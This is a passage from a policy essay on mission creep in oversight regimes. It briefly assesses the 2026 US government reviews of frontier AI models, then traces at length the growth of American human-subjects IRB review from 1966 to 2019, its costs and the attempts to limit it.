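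Blackburn proposed the audits openly and would give the work to independent auditors. If Congress adopted her proposal, the audits would be a separate mission. It would be mission creep if officials started scoring political answers during a security review. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about Fable's "alignment" with American interests makes this worry understandable, but there is no public evidence that anyone tested Fable's politics.

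### The American expansions of 2026

The table covers what the federal government did on each dimension of scope in 2026. Some details come from unnamed people who described the August framework to reporters, and outsiders cannot check them until the government publishes the framework.

| Dimension | Documented | Disputed | Unknowable for now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | CAISI's agreements grew from two developers to five. The order added a class of models above a cyber threshold | Whether leaving out open-weight models would help or hurt their developers | The threshold, and whether the framework really leaves out open-weight models | Not creep. The government announced the growth |
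| Harms considered | The order's benchmark covers cyber capabilities | Whether review should also cover biology and loss of control | Whether the framework goes beyond cyber | Creep if officials widened the remit in secret, but nobody has shown that they did |
| Stage | The order allows up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get the model | Whether review should start before internal use | Whether officials see any earlier versions | No known expansion, despite a good case for one |
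| Depth | Officials are considering mandatory incident reports | How much reviewers need to see | Whether a developer's staff lose access to a model during review | Heavier procedure for much the same harms, and not creep so far |
| Power over release | Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's launch at the government's request | Whether the danger justified this, and whether export law allowed it | What a developer must do now to satisfy officials | The strongest candidate for creep, but unproven |

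The reported wording leaves it unclear which harms the framework covers. According to Nolan, reports suggest that it applies to closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". "National-security risk" may just restate the order's cyber test. It could also include biology, or a chatbot popular with soldiers, in which case someone widened the scope during two months of private drafting.

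Outsiders can't work this out from the results either. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted Astra for review, and called the process "productive".

On depth, Nolan cites a report that the government would hold submitted models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit employees' use of them. If Alder handed over Heron on 1 April, Alder's engineers might have to wait until May to start using it. The government would then have restricted internal use for a month, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. The possible duty to report incidents is less settled. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's AI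 task force, discussed it on television. The task force must make its recommendations to the president.

Power over release is the hardest dimension to judge. The government acted against Fable under an export law, so a defender can argue that the review itself didn't grow. That argument doesn't apply to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at the government's request, apparently without a legal order. De Mooy writes that the process in June and July appears to have had no published criteria, defined timelines or legal basis, only government pressure.

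So no accountable body openly decided that the government could delay GPT-5.6. It is unclear whether the delay served the review's purpose. A cyber review is meant to give defenders time to prepare, so the two-week delay fit that purpose if the model could do serious damage. Otherwise, it was mission creep or something worse. Congress could give the government a similar power openly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval.

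### When scope shrinks

Reviews can also narrow. AI development was one of the three subjects of the o1 test in 2024, but Lutnick did not include it among the risks he listed when he renamed the American institute in June 2025. His wording was open-ended, so testers could still examine AI development, though nobody was asking them to.

The same questions apply when a subject is removed from testing. Testing AI development still served national security as well as it had in 2024, and the institute had shown that it could do the tests. Companies were using AI more in their research, so the reason for testing still applied. Lutnick made the change in a public statement, but readers had to compare his list with the earlier tests to notice it. The removal also complicates the verdict on ARI's October proposal, which looks like an expansion compared with the 2025 list but partly restores a subject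 that the government was examining in 2024.

The August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which would also narrow the review. Nolan points out that this would leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies were never likely to volunteer for a review run by the NSA, so their exclusion may matter less than it seems. The exclusion matters more for American developers of open models, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

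Under ARI's blueprint, regulators could add risk domains but could never summarily remove one, because the statute would list them. A rule like this would have protected AI development from being dropped as a risk domain in 2025. But if a domain turned out to be harmless, it would still stay on the list until Congress removed it or the law expired after nine years.

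## How human-subjects review grew from 1966 to 2019

Human-subjects review in the United States began in 1966 as a condition on grants from a federal health agency worried about dangerous medical experiments. By the early 2000s, university committees were also deciding whether historians could record old people's memories. Congress and federal departments openly chose part of this expansion. The rest came from standard forms, letters of advice and nervous administrators, which fits the definition of mission creep much better.

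### The first grant conditions

In 1963 a respected cancer researcher, with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital. He was sure this was safe, so he did not explain the experiment or ask for consent. Newspapers reported the experiment the next year. The NIH's director, James Shannon, was also worried that medical research was moving from observing patients to experimenting on them.

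In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, announced that the Public Health Service, the NIH's parent agency, would fund research on people only if the investigator's colleagues had reviewed it first. Zachary Schrag's *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (2009) identifies this as the first federal requirement for IRBs outside the government. The requirement was clearly about medicine, since reviewers had to weigh a study's potential medical benefits. Dael Wolfle, who had helped write the recommendation behind it, later said it was "most assuredly not our intent" to cover surveys and questionnaires.

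Shannon disagreed. He thought a scientist who asked an insecure person about his sex life caused more trouble than one who used a needle. Congressman Cornelius Gallagher had held hearings on privacy in 1965 and asked the Public Health Service to make sure that its personality tests and questionnaires were voluntary and protected privacy, but he hadn't asked for committees to approve them.

The NIH consulted social scientists in the summer of 1966. They accepted that their research could invade privacy or cause distress, but many doubted that a local committee could judge it. They expected some committees to be over-zealous, some to lack expertise, and some to be used in faculty feuds. In December the Public Health Service extended the policy to the behavioural and social sciences anyway. Within ten months, the agency had widened both the studies covered and the harms considered, without a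 new law or a scandal in social research. It did so openly, and Stewart promised to speak to any institution that stopped harmless work.

In 1971 the agency's parent, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, applied the requirement to all research it sponsored. Its guide for institutions listed discomfort, harassment and invasion of privacy among the possible harms. Few people complained at the time.

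### Tuskegee and the rules of 1974

In July 1972 the reporter Jean Heller revealed that the Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in 399 Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", according to the sociologist Sarah Babb's *Regulating Human Research*. They withheld penicillin after it proved to be a cure, and prevented some of the men from getting it elsewhere.

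The 1966 policy was in force for the last six years of the Tuskegee study, one of the worst experiments in the country's history. Although review had spread to questionnaires by then, it missed the study because the policy applied to people who received the agency's grants, and the agency ran the study itself.

Congress held hearings in 1973, mostly on medical abuses such as unjustified sterilisation. The only non-medical research senators investigated was behavioural, such as attempts to change people's conduct with rewards and punishments, and its use in prisons and mental hospitals worried them most. Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed a national board to review all federally funded medical experiments on people. Officials at the department feared Congress would take the job away from them, so they rushed out their own regulations on 30 May 1974. Charles McCarthy, who helped write the rules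 and later ran the office that enforced them, conceded that the department had bypassed the usual checks in its hurry and produced "a set of flawed regulations".

Congress was satisfied, and a few weeks later it passed the National Research Act. The Act required institutions with grants from the department to have review boards, and it gave the department the power to regulate those boards. It covered "biomedical and behavioral research", but the department's regulations covered any human-subjects research the department funded, and they counted social injury as a harm alongside physical and psychological injury. Hardly anyone noticed the difference. Officials had promised to consider a separate policy for social science, but they never wrote one.

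The regulations also gave the boards more power than the Act had. Congress had asked for boards to review research, but under the regulations the department would not support a study that put people at risk unless a board had approved it, so each board could veto the grant.

### The Belmont Report and a broad definition of research

The Act also set up a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 is still the main statement of research ethics in the United States. Under its principles, researchers must respect people's right to decide for themselves, which in practice means informed consent. They must also keep risks low and justify them by the likely benefits, and choose subjects fairly instead of using whoever is poor or easy to reach. These principles deepened review, because boards now had to consider who would bear the risk as well as how large it was.

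The commission had a bigger effect on scope through its definitions. To separate research from ordinary medical care, it defined research as a formal investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A doctor who gives an unusual drug to a hundred patients to find out whether it works is doing research, while one who tries it to help a single patient is treating her. The commission defined a human subject as a person about whom a researcher obtained either data through interaction or identifiable private information. Together, these definitions also cover a student who asks her neighbours why they vote.

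The commission wanted IRBs to review all such research at any institution with federal health funding, whoever paid for the study. It had little evidence that this was necessary. According to Schrag, the commission's own survey of 2,039 projects found three in which a breach of confidentiality had harmed or embarrassed someone, or about 0.15%. Of the 729 behavioural projects, four reported harmful effects. A survey like this misses unreported harm, but the commission didn't look much further. Its staff sociologist admitted in 1978 that the commission was applying the rules to educational research without having examined it in any detail.

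### The exemptions of 1981

In 1979 the department's officials argued over how much of this to adopt. Its lawyers wanted to exempt most surveys. Peter Hamilton, the deputy general counsel, argued that boards would have to read hundreds of innocuous surveys to find a harmful one, which would distract them from riskier research. Health officials replied that a leaked answer about mental illness or childhood misbehaviour could stigmatise someone for life, but they gave no example of a study in which this had happened. Both sides agreed that most social research should be exempt.

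The most determined critic outside the department was Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT. In 1975, MIT's review board barred his colleague from interviewing Boston activists who were breaking the law to oppose school busing, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. The board was protecting the subjects from a real danger, but it was also preventing anyone at MIT from asking lawbreakers about their politics, which Pool considered an attack on free speech.

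Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's IRB, proposed that research on competent adults should need no review unless it deceived them, intruded on their persons, or withheld resources they needed or were used to. He accepted that conversations could hurt people, but thought a free society had to run that risk, as it does with journalism.

HHS (1981), as the renamed Department of Health and Human Services is known, published its final rules on 26 January of that year. It rejected Pattullo's formula in favour of a list of exemptions. A survey or interview study needed review only if it met all three of these conditions:

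- the researcher recorded the answers in a way that could identify people
- disclosure could expose them to legal liability or damage their finances or employability
- the questions dealt with sensitive aspects of their own behaviour, such as drug use or sex.

Review was also compulsory only for research that HHS funded. The department claimed that the rules excluded most social science, and most of the critics were pleased. McCarthy later admitted that he had misled the outgoing secretary and Ronald Reagan's transition team about how lenient the rules were. He had given the rules a title beginning "Diminished Regulations" and expected that nobody would read past it in the secretary's last weeks. The rules did, however, reduce the legal requirements for researchers without HHS funding.

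### Twenty-eight words in the Common Rule

A committee of federal employees, chaired by McCarthy, then tried to give all agencies the same rules. It produced the Common Rule, which seventeen agencies eventually adopted. The rule took effect on 19 August 1991, according to HHS's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991).

The committee deleted the third condition, on sensitive behaviour, and added damage to reputation to the harms in the second. Suppose a sociologist records named factory workers' opinions of their manager. The workers could lose their jobs if their answers leaked, but their opinions aren't a sensitive aspect of their own behaviour. The 1981 rules therefore exempted these interviews, while the Common Rule required review.

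Schrag calls this backsliding. The committee held no open meetings and gave no reason for the deletion. But calling it mission creep would be too simple, because the agencies published their proposals in the Federal Register in 1986 and 1988 and invited comments both times. Almost nobody affected by the decision noticed it. The few comments that the committee reported on its first proposal asked for more regulation. Pool had died in 1984, and nobody had taken over his campaign.

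### The pledge to review unfunded research

Review spread much less publicly to research without federal money. A university that wants federal research grants must give the government an "assurance", a signed promise about how it will protect human subjects. In early 1981, soon after HHS had limited compulsory review to research it funded, McCarthy announced that his office would distribute model assurances. These encouraged universities to apply the federal standards to all their human-subjects research, whatever its funding. By 1985 Pattullo estimated that most universities had signed one.

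Suppose a university had 1,000 studies involving people, and HHS funded 200 of them. The 1981 rules required review of at most those 200, but once an administrator signed the model assurance, the university had promised to apply the federal rules to all 1,000. A single standard was probably easier to run than two, and a university might reasonably think that volunteers deserve the same protection whoever is paying. But Congress never decided that the rules should cover studies HHS didn't fund, and HHS had just publicly decided not to require it.

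The pledge was optional. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) points out that institutions choose whether to review research that has no federal funding, and that at least 174 had opted out of the pledge by 2006. A university that opted out could still require review under its own policy.

### Who decides that a study is exempt

The 1981 exemptions didn't specify who would decide whether a study qualified. The department's lawyers had intended researchers to decide for themselves. They had weighed the chance of abuse against the burden of checking, and concluded that a check might differ little from the review it was supposed to replace. The published rules didn't include this explanation. Some IRB chairs soon began requiring researchers to submit their plans to establish that they were exempt from review. In 1983 an official at the National Science Foundation who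 had helped to draft the rules called such policies "contradictory". As late as 1988, HHS accepted either practice.

In 1995 the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), the small federal office that oversaw IRBs, advised them in a letter that investigators "should not have the authority" to decide that their own research was exempt. OPRR did this without changing the regulations or asking for public comment. Separate OPRR guidance allowed institutions to ignore the exemptions and send every study to an IRB.

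The advice is defensible, since a researcher in a hurry has an interest in finding her own study exempt. OHRP, the office's successor, still gives conflict of interest as its reason in its *Exempt Research Determination FAQs*. According to the same page, the regulations do not specify who decides. In practice, "exempt" came to mean that someone in an office had looked at the study and decided it needed no further review. The advice thus gave the office a say over research that HHS had tried to remove from review in 1981.

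### The federal suspensions

By the late 1990s IRBs had too much to do. In June 1998 the HHS inspector general warned that their effectiveness was "in jeopardy", according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). Volunteers were trying to supervise a much larger industry with a system designed for the research of the 1970s. OPRR then began to punish institutions that had fallen behind, halting research at a Chicago medical centre in the autumn of 1998 and at a veterans' hospital in Los Angeles the following March.

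On 10 May 1999 OPRR suspended enrolment at Duke University Medical Center, one of the country's leading teaching hospitals. The suspension affected about 2,000 studies, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999). Inspectors had found board meetings without a quorum, poor records, and two officials from Duke's grants office on the board that judged the research. Duke had had since December to fix these problems, but OPRR considered its progress inadequate.

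The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Suspends Clinical Research at Duke* (1999) reported no evidence of physical injury to any research subject. But the inspectors had also looked at the records of eight meetings at which the board made about 1,000 decisions, or about 125 per meeting. At two minutes per decision, each meeting would last more than four hours. OPRR had reason to worry about more than missing paperwork, because a board working at that speed could easily miss a dangerous study.

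Duke extended the halt to all its clinical research, whoever funded it. One doctor had to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of an experimental therapy. OPRR lifted the suspension after four days, once Duke had agreed to set up a second board, train its members and file quarterly reports. Within a year OPRR and the Food and Drug Administration had halted some or all clinical research at seven more centres.

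In May 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, inhaled the chemical hexamethonium. She soon developed a cough, went into intensive care and died on 2 June, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002). On 19 July the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which had replaced OPRR, suspended federally funded human research at the medical school and several related institutions, which stopped about 2,400 studies.

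OHRP's letter (2001) described serious failures. Both the researchers and the board had missed published reports linking the chemical to lung damage, which a routine database search would have found. The supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only, but the consent form called it a "medication". The first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, and the researchers gave the chemical to others before these symptoms had cleared.

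Seven of the letter's numbered findings concern this study, and another 21 concern how Hopkins's boards worked in general. Some of these general findings were also serious, such as the finding that the boards never discussed most new studies at a meeting. Others were about records, such as missing minutes for 18 of the last 21 meetings. OHRP also complained that consent forms left out important information because the boards preferred short ones, and that the forms were hard to understand. An administrator's safest response to the first complaint would be to make every form longer, which would do little to make the forms easier to understand.

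Hopkins called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. An OHRP spokesman replied that the office was protecting people's lives. OHRP lifted the suspension after four days, once Hopkins had produced a plan to correct the problems.

### Why universities did more than the rules required

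Babb calls the years after these suspensions an era of "hypercompliance", in which institutions adopted the most conservative reading of every rule. She attributes this partly to how the federal office, OHRP, works. When she visited, it had 22 employees to oversee more than ten thousand IRBs. It had no authority to set binding precedents on ethical questions, so its inspectors mostly checked whether a board had followed and documented the required procedures. A university might never be inspected, but if it was, it would need a record of every step in every decision.

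Universities also had trouble learning in advance what would satisfy an inspector. In The Duke Chronicle's *Medical Center officials push federal oversight agency* (2000), Duke's leaders complained that well-meaning institutions could read the regulations differently and asked the government to approve their procedures beforehand.

The Hopkins suspension put $300 million of federal money at risk, according to PBS NewsHour's *Research Halt*. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing that much would be worth $30,000 to avoid, more than many interview projects cost. An administrator who let the wrong study skip board review might lose the university its grants, whereas sending a harmless interview study to the board would delay the researcher by some weeks. Hopkins got its money back within days, so the fear was probably out of proportion, but administrators could not count on such a quick reversal.

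Universities therefore hired specialists. Until the late 1990s, a typical IRB had an unpaid faculty chairman and one clerical assistant. By 2007, more than half of the offices in one survey had at least three full-time staff. Staff increasingly decided themselves which studies were exempt and what researchers had to change. These offices kept better records than volunteers had. According to Babb, they also brought unfunded and exempt research further into the review system, although no new rule required it.

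The effect went well beyond what regulators had demanded. OHRP's order against Hopkins had spared the School of Public Health and the main Homewood campus, but administrators elsewhere applied the lesson they drew from a fatal drug experiment even to researchers who only asked questions.

### Oral history goes in and comes partly out

Oral historians record people's recollections and usually archive the recordings, with names attached, for others to use. Regulators barely discussed oral history in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1979, even the health officials who wanted to keep some surveys under review proposed exempting historical research, and the 1981 rules did not require review of most interviews.

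The Common Rule suited oral history badly. Interviewees are nearly always identifiable, because anonymous recordings are worth much less to historians, and many recollections could damage someone's reputation. Once federal officials advised researchers not to decide for themselves whether their work was exempt, historians had to ask an office before they could start.

The boards then applied medical habits to oral history. Kristi Hottenstein, of the University of Michigan-Flint, describes boards that expected to see all the questions beforehand, although oral historians base each question on the previous answer. Some historians reported demands to delete their tapes and shred the transcripts. That is a sensible way to protect a patient in a drug trial, but the tapes and transcripts are what an oral historian sets out to produce.

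In 2003 OHRP agreed that most oral history fell outside the regulations because it doesn't produce "generalizable knowledge". The commission had chosen that phrase to separate research from medical treatment, so it excluded oral history only by accident. It also implied that historians don't generalise. Universities could still review oral history, so the complaints continued. In 2006 the Oral History Association endorsed a report by the American Association of University Professors, which wanted a complete exemption for surveys, interviews and observation in public places.

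In January 2017, the agencies revised the Common Rule so that oral history, journalism and biography don't count as research if they focus directly on the particular people they are about. The revision generally took effect in 2019.

The rule still draws an odd line between similar interviews. A historian who asks a retired miner about the strike of 1984 in order to tell his story needs no federal approval. If a sociologist asks him and forty other people the same questions to learn why strikes fail, her study counts as research under the rule, and she has to establish that it is exempt or submit it for review. In IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017), Schrag argued that the changes fell short for social science in general.

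### Did abuses in social research justify the expansion?

Defenders of IRBs argue that social research had scandals of its own. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys used deception to study men who met for sex in public lavatories, at a time when exposure could have ruined them. Other researchers secretly recorded jury deliberations. Stanley Milgram led volunteers to believe they were giving painful electric shocks to a stranger. A training course that many IRBs use teaches that scandals in both medical and social research drove the regulations.

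Schrag went through the officials' papers and found little evidence for this account. McCarthy mentioned Humphreys and the juries in public in 1983, but not in the memos he wrote while shaping the rules. When he had to defend the regulation of social science in December 1980, the best evidence he could find was a letter that Gallagher had sent in 1965. Pattullo's formula would still have required review of studies that deceived people, so the Humphreys case was not a reason to reject it.

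This shows that the scandals didn't cause the rules, but it doesn't show that social research is harmless. McCarthy argued that documented abuses were rare because review was working. Schrag objects, correctly, that McCarthy had no evidence for this. But review may also explain the low figures in the commission's survey, because some boards were already reviewing social research by then. The National Academies also note that problems in social research have attracted less media attention than those in medicine, so some may have gone unrecorded. Defenders of review have a good case for reviewing studies that involve deception or people who can't easily refuse, but a much weaker one for reviewing ordinary conversations with adults who know they are talking to a researcher.

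Another defender, the sociologist Laura Stark, argues that officials meant to regulate social research from the start. Schrag largely accepts that they had it in mind, but says they thought about it "just not very hard". They were sincerely worried about privacy, but they borrowed a safeguard from medicine without studying what social scientists did or whether another safeguard would protect people better. Schrag attributes the breadth of the rules partly to health officials' reluctance to give up authority.

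### Rules, bureaucracy or fear

Schrag and Babb disagree about what brought social scientists back under review after 1981. Schrag emphasises the rewritten exemptions of 1991 and the letter of 1995. Babb attributes their return to universities reinterpreting the existing rules after the federal crackdown.

The dates support Schrag's account of how the expansion began. An anthropologist reported complaints about the review of small projects in 1994, and in 1996 a sociologist regretted that researchers had lost the freedom of an earlier generation. Duke's suspension came later, in 1999. But Schrag also writes that IRBs have become increasingly assertive since the late 1990s, which fits Babb's account. Most likely, the changes of the early 1990s allowed universities to review nearly everything, and fear after the suspensions led them to do so.

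Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist concerned mainly with medical research, puts more of the blame on federal enforcement in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023). He argues that officials who feared the next scandal punished universities severely, and the universities responded by protecting themselves from blame. Babb agrees that the punishments set off the change, but she also thinks the government was too weak to explain what it wanted, so each university had to guess. If Whitney is right, milder enforcement should make boards more reasonable. On Babb's account it might not be enough, because universities that still didn't know what the rules required would have good reason to keep their specialists and files.

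## What the growth of human-subjects review cost, and what was done to limit it

The growth of human-subjects review matters if it burdens research without making it much safer. Researchers have measured some of the burden, mainly delay, but nobody has measured how much harm review prevents, so neither its critics nor its defenders can show whether the growth was worthwhile.

### How long review takes

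The most reliable figures are averages for particular places. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales, Australia, spent an average of 77 days in ethics review in 2012. Committees had them for 45 of those days and researchers for the other 32, presumably while making changes the committees had asked for.

Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites a large study in which the median time from the kickoff call to a central board's approval was 216 days. Some of that time probably went to preparing the application, so the board wasn't responsible for the whole delay. Pearce wants terminally ill patients to have more say over research risks, and he picks evidence that supports his case. His best example is a "Real-Time IRB" study that cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8.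 About 44 of the original 63 days were avoidable, unless the quicker decisions were worse, which Pearce doesn't discuss.

The evidence for the longest delays is anecdotal. The Institute for Progress found cases in which IRBs held up research for more than a year, but it relied on informal interviews, so it's unclear how common such cases are. In the worst case, a study of a rare disease that used only stored samples took two and a half years to approve. The university discouraged the investigators from writing their own application and sent them to an official "IRB writer", who took six months to produce a first draft. The Institute later described the study to a commercial review board independent of any university, which said the study would almost certainly have been exempt, at a cost of $1,105 and after about a week's wait. The board had a financial incentive to say so, but even if it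 had taken ten times as long as it estimated, it would have been much faster than the university.

Other accounts of IRBs are mixed. The blogger Scott Alexander published one from a surgeon who wanted to take a three-millimetre-wide sliver of skin from incisions he was already making. His IRB required him to read a six-page consent form aloud. All three patients he approached offered to sign after the first page but refused to hear the rest, and he gave up after one day. On the same web page, a scientist who submits a project to an IRB about once a month wrote that no board had ever rejected one or asked for more than trivial changes.

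The 2011 review *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* concluded that IRBs do burden research, but that the evidence was too limited to estimate how much or to guide reform. It made an exception for studies at several sites, where review by many local boards was likely to be burdensome. The Institute for Progress cites a review of 52 studies, apparently this one, as systematic support for the reforms it proposes, but the review's conclusion does not support so strong a claim.

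### Different answers about the same study

IRBs review studies at three levels. For an exempt study, someone in the office checks that it fits an exempt category. Studies with no more than minimal risk can get expedited review, and the full board meets to review riskier ones.

Boards often disagree about which level of review applies. In one case, a university decided that its low-risk survey of medical students was exempt, but 84 boards at other medical schools reviewed it. This took more than 50 person-months of work and cost $120,000, or about $1,400 per board. In another case, 15 sites sent a minimal-risk study of health services to the full board, while two gave it expedited review. These costs and counts were measured, but they come from studies that people wrote up because the process had gone badly.

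When boards disagree, some of them are making mistakes, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. Hunter describes an international study whose investigators complained that an ethics committee in New Zealand was overzealous. He points out that the New Zealand committee could equally have been the only one to spot the risks.

### Counting deaths from delay

Critics' most serious charge is that slow review kills patients by delaying better treatments. They often cite a project led by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins, in which intensive care units used a short checklist to prevent infections. The checklist consisted of steps doctors were already supposed to take, such as washing their hands. OHRP halted the work in 2007 because it considered the project human-subjects research that needed fuller review, but relented early the next year. This shows how far an office can take a broad definition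 of research, though it is a single case.

Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider tried to put a number on the deaths. They used ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988 that tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on people having heart attacks. British doctors could enrol a patient after briefly mentioning the research, while American patients had to sign a detailed form. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the much larger United States about 400. Whitney and Schneider estimated that the trial would have finished eight months sooner if American doctors had enrolled as many patients as British ones. Hunter gives their calculation:

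19,633 eligible American patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives

(The rounded figures multiply to nearly 6,600.) The 5.6% comes from the trial itself and is solid. The eight-month figure is weaker, because it holds only if the consent rules explain the whole difference in recruitment. If they explain half of it, the result falls to about 3,300 lives. The total is therefore an estimate of what might have happened, not a count of deaths.

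One of Hunter's objections is that doctors ought to get patients' consent whether or not a regulation says so, and he argues that the time this takes therefore shouldn't be blamed on regulation. He is right about consent in general, but the form could have been much shorter. Whitney cites an experiment by Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna in which people who read a short consent form understood the study better and were more likely to realise that the drug might be dangerous. At least part of the American delay may therefore have done nothing to protect patients.

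Hunter also notes that ISIS-2 was unusually successful. Delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths, so one can't estimate total deaths by multiplying 6,538 by the number of trials that boards delay.

His main objection is that researchers work on something else while they wait for approval, so roughly the same amount of research gets done. This is less convincing because the results still arrive later. Suppose better treatments save 600 more people each year than the year before. If review delays every new treatment by two months, about 100 people a year die who would otherwise have lived.

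According to Alexander's summary on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Whitney argues in his later book that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. If that were even roughly true, the system would be indefensible. But the figure for deaths caused depends on estimates like the one for ISIS-2, and the figure for deaths prevented is even harder to check.

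### Whether review protects anyone

In 2023 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that neither OHRP nor the Food and Drug Administration had assessed how well IRBs protect research subjects. The agencies checked whether boards followed the regulations, but they hadn't worked out how to check whether following them protected subjects.

Academics haven't done much better at measuring whether review boards protect people. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) looked for every empirical study of American boards and found more than 40. Grady later said that none of them had tried to measure how well IRBs protected people, according to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*. A wider search, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes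 and colleagues, 2015), found no agreement on what a good ethics review would look like. It also found no research that followed boards over time, so nobody could tell whether they were getting better or worse.

This gap is understandable because, as the University of Pennsylvania notes, it is much easier to document a harm than to show that a review prevented one. If a board rejects a dangerous experiment, no one can observe the harm it would have caused. A researcher may also drop a bad idea because she knows the board would reject it, and the board will never hear about it.

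Serious harm is also rare. If 1 volunteer in 10,000 would come to serious harm without review, and review halved that rate, a study would need about 470,000 volunteers with review and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An ethics committee would also have to agree to let half the volunteers take part without review.

Boards could keep better records. In a comment that Alexander published, Whitney says there is no national database of rejected proposals, and that he knows of no board that tracks how many it turned down as abusive. Hunter quotes critics who complained in 2004 that no one could say how many Americans took part in research or how many died as a result.

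The limited evidence available is about what boards do. Hunter mentions a study of committees' decision letters, which suggested that most of the harms they prevented were fairly minor. Charles Lidz and colleagues observed 20 IRB panels at 10 large medical institutions as they reviewed 104 studies. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that the boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but didn't compare the study's risks with its benefits in half the reviews. In 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, they didn't discuss how to reduce the risk. Some members may have considered these things silently beforehand, but comparing risks with benefits is a large part of why the boards exist, so one would expect them to mention it.

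IRB review may have benefits besides preventing injuries. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch told Undark (2024) that approval means a group of reasonable people thought the study was acceptable to offer, not that nothing bad will happen. That assurance has some value for a volunteer who can't judge the study herself, which helps explain why few critics want to abolish review of risky medical experiments. It has much less value for someone a historian wants to interview about a strike.

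### The Illinois White Paper

Most attempts at reform have therefore tried to keep review for dangerous research and reduce it elsewhere. The Illinois White Paper, which a panel of researchers wrote in the mid-2000s, was the best-known statement of this approach. It argued that boards were spending too much effort on bureaucratic procedure and on fields that their methods did not suit, which left less for biomedical research. The panel's chair, C. K. Gunsalus of the University of Illinois, wanted to "clear the underbrush" so that boards could concentrate on serious risks.

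The White Paper asked researchers to collect data on what boards do, and asked OHRP for more specific guidance on social research. It also recommended that boards share examples of good practice, such as approved consent forms, and stop reviewing journalism and oral history.

Five years later the results were modest, according to Relias Media's *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review*. A new journal was helping research on IRBs grow quickly, but its editor, Joan Sieber, said that "we really don't have a way of figuring out whether IRBs protect human subjects". OHRP had added some examples from social research to its guidance but hadn't produced its promised guidance on oral history. Schrag counted fewer than a dozen institutions, including Columbia and Princeton, that had removed or limited review of oral history on their own.

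Sieber thought universities were afraid to use what researchers had learned. If a study went wrong, she said, the first person to lose her job would be the IRB administrator, who has no tenure. Gunsalus said institutions were waiting for federal direction. The White Paper's remedies depended on people who had little to gain from adopting them, and it gave nobody the power to require their adoption.

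### Exemptions, exclusions and yearly reviews

The 1981 exemptions were the first serious limit on review, but they worked poorly once universities took over deciding which studies qualified. Since 2019, the revised Common Rule has even required "limited IRB review" for some categories of exempt research.

The 2019 exclusion of oral history, journalism and biography is stronger than an exemption, because work that doesn't count as research doesn't need one. A university can still insist on reviewing this work, but can no longer plausibly claim that the federal government requires it to.

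The revised rule also dropped the requirement for yearly review of some studies. Boards previously had to re-examine every approved study at least once a year, even if only data analysis remained. They no longer have to do so at that stage, or for studies eligible for expedited review. A board can still require a yearly review of such a study, but it has to record its reasons.

This last detail is clever because the board that wants more review now has to do the extra paperwork. A nervous university can still add yearly forms of its own.

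### The rule against weighing long-range effects

The Common Rule also limits what a board may count as a risk. Under section 46.111, a board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy.

Suppose an economist wants to interview unemployed people to learn whether smaller benefits would make them find work sooner. The board can consider whether her records might leak and embarrass the people she interviews, but not whether Congress might read her results and cut everyone's benefits. Without this rule, a board could block almost any study whose conclusions its members expected to dislike.

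The rule is lopsided, because the same section tells boards to count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour. The economist can argue that her findings would improve policy, but the board can't object that they would make it worse. This bias is probably deliberate, and it suits a system meant to protect the people in the study.

The written limit survived the revision of the Common Rule, and Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) write in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that only the United States prohibits its ethics committees from considering such consequences. The limit may have lasted because it applies without anyone having to decide that a study qualifies. It is harder to know how well boards obey it, because they deliberate in private and researchers have no formal appeal. Lidz and his colleagues found that boards often asked for changes to a study's design, which people usually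 consider outside the boards' remit. A member who disliked the economist's question could criticise her sampling instead.

### One board for many sites

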